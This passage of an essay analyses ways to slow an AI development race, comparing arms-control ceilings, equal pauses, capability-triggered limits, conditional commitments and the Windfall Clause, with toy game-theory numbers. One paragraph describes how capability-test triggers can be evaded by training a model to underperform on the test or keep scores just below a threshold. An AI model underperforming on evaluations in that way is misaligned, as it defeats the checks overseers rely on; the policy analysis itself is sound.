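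The launcher limits did not account for missile quality. Article IV, reproduced in NTI's *SALT 1*, allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles, and a launcher counted as one even if its new missile carried several warheads. Some Americans also objected to the unequal limits. The commentary *The Aftermath of SALT* argued that the United States should not accept a lower number than the Soviet Union in a permanent agreement. A five-year limit was easier to accept because the side with the lower ceiling could soon ask for a better one.

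Amodei has offered SALT as a model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. An opinion column in The New Indian Express objects that nobody can count a rate of self-improvement the way a satellite counts missiles. From outside, a data centre training a model's successor looks the same as one answering users' questions.

That is a good objection to a speed limit, but it applies less to a ceiling on chips or large data centres. A ceiling would have the same weakness as Article IV. If each side may own a million chips and one side's chips become twice as fast, that side doubles its computing power without breaking the limit. Negotiators could cap total computing power instead, but inspectors would then need to know what each chip can do, and the cap would still not cover improvements in algorithms.

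### Equal delays

An equal delay looks fair because everybody stops for the same length of time. The largest proposal of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes building superintelligence soon would probably cause human extinction. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose halting frontier AI development worldwide until researchers are justifiably confident that it can resume safely, which they say could take decades.

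An equal delay appeals more to a follower that expects to stay behind than to one that expects to catch up. Suppose a one-year pause is worth 10 units in safety to each of two developers, and the follower loses 4 units to the leader for each year it spends in second place. If the follower expects to stay second anyway, pausing doesn't change its position. Each side gains 10, so the follower signs at any r below 1. If the follower was about to draw level, the pause keeps it in second place for an extra year. It then gains 6 while the leader gains 14, so it signs only if r is below about 0.43.

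The follower the leader most wants to stop is therefore the most likely to refuse. The leader could offer to pause for longer than the follower. This would work like a side payment, but the leader would lose part of its lead. Barnett and Scher mention sharing the benefits of AI as one possible way to bring countries into an agreement, but they don't specify how that would work.

Another proposal is to first build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to monitor AI development and stop it if governments decide to. Building it would change the ranking of countries much less than a halt would, so a country that is behind has less reason to refuse. A country might still object if it expected the leader to control the switch.

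### Limits triggered by capability

A limit can also take effect when a model reaches a certain capability instead of on a certain date. Suppose a leader is at level 10, a follower is at level 8, and both climb one level a month. Suppose also that nobody may go beyond level 12 without new safeguards, which take six months to develop.

An agreement might require AI developers to pause until they have safeguards that meet a safety standard. If each developer has to produce its own, the leader might pause from month 2 to month 8 and the follower from month 4 to month 10, so the leader keeps its two-month lead. If the leader shares its safeguards as soon as they are ready, both resume in month 8 and the lead is gone. If it shares them a month later, the lead shrinks to one month. The two sides can therefore bargain over when the leader shares without changing the safety standard.

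The New Indian Express column argues that such checkpoints freeze the rank order at the moment governments adopt them. This is roughly true when developers work separately, and a new company that can't afford the certification would be even worse off. But the checkpoints don't freeze the order when developers share the safeguards.

Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research, and Amodei wants a longer wait for every developer. Both waits have triggers of this kind. If the longer wait did not apply to models that only matched the frontier, it would delay the leader more than its followers.

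Terms triggered by a model's test score are difficult to apply because the test may not measure what the model can really do. A developer could train the model to do badly on the test, or keep its score just below the trigger while improving it in ways the test doesn't cover. An evaluator with full access to the company might notice, but a foreign evaluator is unlikely to get that access to a military model and may not know the model exists.

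### Commitments that depend on rivals

A developer that fears holding back alone can promise restraint on condition that its rivals promise it too. In the earlier stag hunt, a developer with an r of 0.5 held back only if it was at least 50 per cent sure that its rival would too. A conditional promise doesn't require that confidence, because the developer keeps racing if the rival doesn't sign. Anthropic offered an informal version in June, when it called for a pause that would start only if other well-resourced laboratories joined.

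In economics, an assurance contract is a promise that takes effect only when enough others have made it too. If every developer has to sign, any one of them can block the contract. A lower threshold solves this but leaves somebody outside. In the earlier example with five developers, those with an r of 0.75 would stay in a slowdown of four companies but not in one of three, so they could sign a contract that took effect only once four had signed. To prevent free riding, the contract would also have to lapse if one of the four left.

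A conditional promise gets rivals to sign but does not make them comply. In the stag hunt, two developers with an r between 3/4 and 1 would both sign and then cheat. The promise also doesn't change how the gains are divided, so B would still refuse the split of 9 and 3 at r = 0.6, even if it were certain that A would keep its word.

### Sharing the winnings

The best-developed proposal for sharing the prize is by O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*. AI companies would sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous. The amount depends on how large a company's annual profit is compared with the output of the whole world. They offer these rates as an illustration:

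| Part of annual profit, as a share of world output | Share the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, about 1.8 per cent of world output, and gives away $488 billion. The promise costs little now because the company will probably never have to pay. Even for a company with a 1 per cent chance of such profits, they estimate the present cost at about $650 million.

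The money would go to the public rather than to the losing companies, so it is a poor side payment. In the case of A and B, A has to pay B only a little over 1.5 units for B to sign. If A gives the money to charity instead, B's own gain stays at 3, and A has to give away more than 4 units before B signs. A losing company with r = 0 gets nothing from the donation unless it cares about the charity.

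*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds that last possibility to Armstrong's race model. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster was 70 per cent. If the winner gives away half of its prize and the companies value a donated dollar as much as a dollar of their own, the risk falls to 40 per cent under the model's formulas. If they value it half as much, the risk is 55 per cent, and if they don't value it at all, the risk stays at 70 per cent. The illustrative rates would reduce the risk much less, because a company whose profits were 2 per cent of world output would give away only about a tenth of them. If companies valued donated money half as much as their own, the risk would fall only to about 68 per cent.

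The two works disagree about timing. O'Keefe and colleagues think companies should sign soon, because a company with a clear prospect of huge profits would be less willing to. In the race model, companies often remain willing after they learn who is ahead. One difference is that the model's clause also makes the race safer, which benefits the leader because it would lose the prize in a disaster. Another is that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. A leader that doubted the danger would have much less reason to join.

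The model assumes that the prize can be divided and that the winner pays. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such profits would be among the most powerful organizations in the world and might bribe or threaten judges. They suggest giving the recipients an ownership stake in the company, among other safeguards. Competing AI companies could also swap shares before the race ends, so that each would own part of whatever the other won. Competition authorities might object, but the companies would not have to rely on the winner's promise to pay. States cannot do the same, because one country cannot own a share of another's military advantage.

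### Which terms suit companies, and which suit states

Companies have better ways than states to enforce, pay for and check almost every one of these arrangements.

| Device | Companies under one government | Rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Side payment | Courts enforce the contract; companies pay in cash or shares; auditors check | Each side can only stop its own part of the deal; states pay in trade, technology or security; both see whether the payment arrives |
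| Fixed ratio | A regulator enforces and checks it; companies could buy and sell allowances | The threat of a new build-up enforces it; concessions elsewhere pay for a lower share; each side counts what it can see |
| Ceiling on countable items | A regulator inspects sites and fines cheats; companies could trade allowances | The threat of a new build-up enforces it; a higher ceiling can compensate the weaker side; satellites can count large buildings |
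| Equal delay | The law punishes early starters; a government could compensate followers | Nobody can punish a secret project except by racing; the leader would have to pay; checking needs access to computers |
| Capability trigger | Evaluators with legal access check; the leader pays by sharing safeguards | Retaliation enforces it; the leader may not want to share safeguards; military models stay hidden |
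| Conditional commitment | A regulator certifies that enough companies have joined and punishes those that break their word; no payment needed | Each state judges for itself whether the others comply, and resumes racing if not; no payment needed |
| Shared winnings | Courts enforce it if the winner still obeys them; the winner pays from profits; auditors check | No court can make the winner pay; it cannot divide a military lead; rivals may not know what it has won |

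A limit between companies depends on a government that wants it, since competition law may stop companies from agreeing to one themselves. With such a government, waiting periods, capability triggers and profit-sharing could all work between companies. Between the United States and China, waiting periods and capability triggers would need access to secret computers, and profit-sharing would need a court with authority over both governments.

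A ceiling on large data centres has a better chance between states, because each side can check much of the other's compliance from outside. The two governments could set unequal ceilings, bring them into force only when both had signed, and review them every few years. They could require long notice before either withdrew, as the naval treaty did. The leader could compensate the follower with chips or access to models, in instalments that it could stop if the follower cheated. Such a ceiling would limit the growth of computing power but not how either side used it.

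Companies also can't wait too long to settle their terms. Signing O'Keefe and colleagues' clause costs a company little while nobody knows who will win, and a court can probably enforce it against a company that still has serious competitors. If one company gained a decisive strategic advantage first, its competitors would be no more able to collect their share than a defeated state would.
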